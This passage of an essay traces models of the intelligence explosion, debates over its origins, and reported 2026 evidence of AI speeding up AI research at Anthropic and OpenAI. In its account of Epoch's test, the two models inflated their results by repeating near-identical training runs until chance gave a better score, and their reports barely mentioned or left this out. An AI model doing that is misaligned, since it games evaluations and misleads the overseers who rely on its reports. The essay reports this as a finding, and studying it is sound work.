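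|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 7.4 | No value |
| 100 | 11 | 36 | 22,000 | No value |

When *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. At *r* = 0.5 it drops from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent after twenty years. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the rate stays the same. When *r* is 2, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *kt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*, or ten years here. The first doubling takes five years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Solomonoff's equation behaves this way once *c* is large. After five years the four columns are still close together, so it is hard to tell from early growth which kind of process is under way.

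Replication has an *r* of 1 if *I* is the number of factories, since twice as many factories make twice as many new ones. If *I* is the intelligence of each factory, *k* is zero, because copying a factory doesn't raise its intelligence. The same is true of an industrial explosion.

Teaching has an *r* near 0 if a teacher supplies lessons at a steady pace, and a higher *r* if knowing more makes learning easier. Fogel's evolving predictors got harder to improve as they grew, which corresponds to a negative *r*. Breeding also has an *r* near 0, because it adds a fixed number of IQ points each generation.

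Emulation mainly changes *k*. Suppose a group of scientists could double *I* in about seven years, with *r* equal to 1. If they ran a thousand times as fast and never had to wait for anything, each doubling would take about two and a half days, but growth would still be exponential.

For self-redesign, people disagree about the value of *r*. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build, *r* is 1. If better designers also work proportionately faster, *r* is 2. The thesis could fail if, as in one of Chalmers's examples, a gain of 10 per cent led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then end up only about 21 per cent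 above the starting point.

Fixed delays lower *r*. Engelbart's programmers have an *r* of 2 as long as better tools shorten every step, but *r* falls towards 1 once most of their time is spent on work that tools can't speed up.

The model has no ceiling, no budget and no owner who might stop the process, and it assumes that *r* stays the same from a slow beginner to a mind far beyond ours. It doesn't explain where the first machine came from. It also treats intelligence as one number, although nobody has agreed on a unit. Chalmers notes that an argument that works on one scale can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where exponential growth becomes a straight line. He suggests replacing intelligence with a particular ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and then asking which other abilities rise with it. Scientific ability might rise with programming ability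 without wisdom rising too.

### Whether von Neumann or Butler came first

Muehlhauser and Salamon include von Neumann's 1966 book in a list of earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion. The book does resemble later accounts, since von Neumann's machines build more capable machines, and both he and Good wrote of a critical size and an explosive process.

Von Neumann's machines build their offspring by following a tape, not by using intelligence. The tape changes through accidents, or because somebody adds a description to it. A machine above his complexity threshold could be as mindless as a bacterium. Von Neumann anticipated a chain of increasingly complex machines, but he didn't have Good's reason for expecting each one to be a better designer than the last.

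The shared vocabulary doesn't prove that Good borrowed the idea. Von Neumann's "explosive" passage comes from his 1949 lectures, which did not appear in print until 1966, though Good may have heard of it in other ways. Both men may instead have taken the language from nuclear fission. Turing, who had worked with Good, compared minds to atomic piles in 1950.

Butler anticipated Good's conclusion that machines would surpass people, and he noticed that machines help to make other machines. He did not argue that a more intelligent machine would be better at designing the next one. In *Erewhon*, people do the selecting, and they could keep improving machines in the same way whether or not any machine could think. John Campbell's stories of the 1930s are much closer to Good's argument, because their machines improve through the skill of the machines that design them.

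### Why one idea came to dominate

Some of the reasons are documented. Vinge in 1993, Chalmers in 2010 and Yudkowsky in 2013 all quoted the same passage from Good's 1965 paper. Vinge included the condition that the machine be docile, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky ended the quotation just before it. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which promoted the subject for years. The institute published his 2013 report, and Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote their survey there.

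Chalmers wrote that academics had largely ignored Good's paper and that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and the institute's workshops. His own article then drew 26 responses in an academic journal, according to his reply to them.

How the other technologies developed also mattered. Researchers have not emulated even a worm's brain, and children take twenty years to grow up, while AI programs now write most of the code at leading AI companies. OpenAI wants the law to require AI laboratories to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Regulators have little reason to ask for similar reports on self-reproducing factories, since nobody has built one.

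Other explanations are plausible but have less evidence. Recursive self-improvement may have spread as an idea because it can follow almost any other route, so people who disagreed about how the first superhuman mind would arise could agree about how the next one would. The crimes committed in the name of eugenics may have made breeding an unwelcome subject. Programmers, who did much of the writing on internet forums, may have found it natural to think of a mind as editable code. Good also wrote memorable phrases, and "the last invention" is easier to remember than the details of a 29-state cellular automaton.

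### AI research in late 2026

By late 2026, people could begin to measure part of the process. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

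The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

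Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than a doubling. In informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People often misjudge how much AI helps them, but both figures could be right. If 55 per cent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Thomas Kwa,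 a researcher at METR, similarly argues that faster coding has limited benefit if the rest of the job is a bottleneck.

OpenAI found that its agents were more successful at some research tasks than others. They succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but in only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, though OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

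People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One researcher said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

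The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for the slowness of its own method, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

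Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method during training, yet they failed to match it. So at least in this test, it was difficult to carry out an idea as well as to come up with one.

### Whether this is the process Good described

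The comparison depends partly on which version of Good's argument one uses. In his 1965 version, an ultraintelligent machine does the designing and people are no longer needed. Nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI resembles that yet. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there are some signs it will soon contribute more by itself.

Good's 1958 lecture is a much better match. In it, people use a good enough machine to design a better one, and the machine doesn't have to surpass anybody. The present arrangement also resembles Engelbart's loop, because people and tools improve the tools together, but the tool is now a mind of sorts and can take over the jobs its users do one by one.

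Definitions vary just as widely today. OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor without human help. A company can therefore be far along by the first definition without having started by the second.

Recursive self-improvement requires each new system to be better than the last at producing the next. There is some evidence of this from Anthropic's staff, who estimated that the newest internal model raised their productivity by twice as much as they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, but they concern how much each model helps to produce the next.

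The work that people must still do limits the pace of progress, just as waiting for experiments limits a fast emulation. Progress can go faster as AI takes over more tasks, but this limit disappears only when AI can do all of them. Epoch's test suggests that inventing new methods is one of the tasks people must still do.

### The sceptics and their critics

Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder directly challenges Solomonoff's equation, which assumes that twice as many scientists always make computers cheaper twice as fast. In Thorstad's chip figures, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings of capacity. If research keeps getting harder at that rate, the machine community's growth eventually depends on *c* to the power of about 1.7, instead of 2. Under the modified equation, *c* still reaches infinity in a finite time, but later.

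This defence of the intelligence explosion is weaker than it looks. The calculation depends on the assumptions that research needs only researchers and that buyers can get as many machine scientists as they can pay for. AI research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time, so extra researchers add little if they are all waiting for the same processors.

METR looked for such bottlenecks and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Better researchers can also choose better experiments, though nobody knows how far that could replace computing power.

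Extrapolating from a single doubling of pace is risky in either direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that simply extending the trend could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If *r* is 2, the next doubling should take half as long, but if companies have had a one-off gain from a new kind of tool, the pace will level off at its new rate.

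Benchmarks may not settle which of these is happening. The full title of METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". An index also has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" partly reflects the scale its makers chose. Benchmark tasks are well specified, which excludes much of what scientists do when they decide what to work on.

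Some philosophers rejected the argument at an earlier stage. In a piece for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's published article defines them by comparing levels of intelligence, which some critics think is impossible. Prinz (2013) thought a more serious problem was that humanity might die out long before a singularity. Chalmers's conclusion already allows for this, since it holds only if no disaster intervenes.

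Hanson objects that no one project should pull far ahead, because he expects improvements to come from the whole economy, with each AI contributing a tiny part. Yudkowsky replies that an AI able to reinvest in its own software might not need the rest of the economy for long. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* narrows the disagreement by arguing that one AI ends up dominant only if self-improvement is the fastest way to gain ability. If buying, copying or stealing other people's discoveries works better, rivals can keep up, and the intelligence explosion would happen across an industry.
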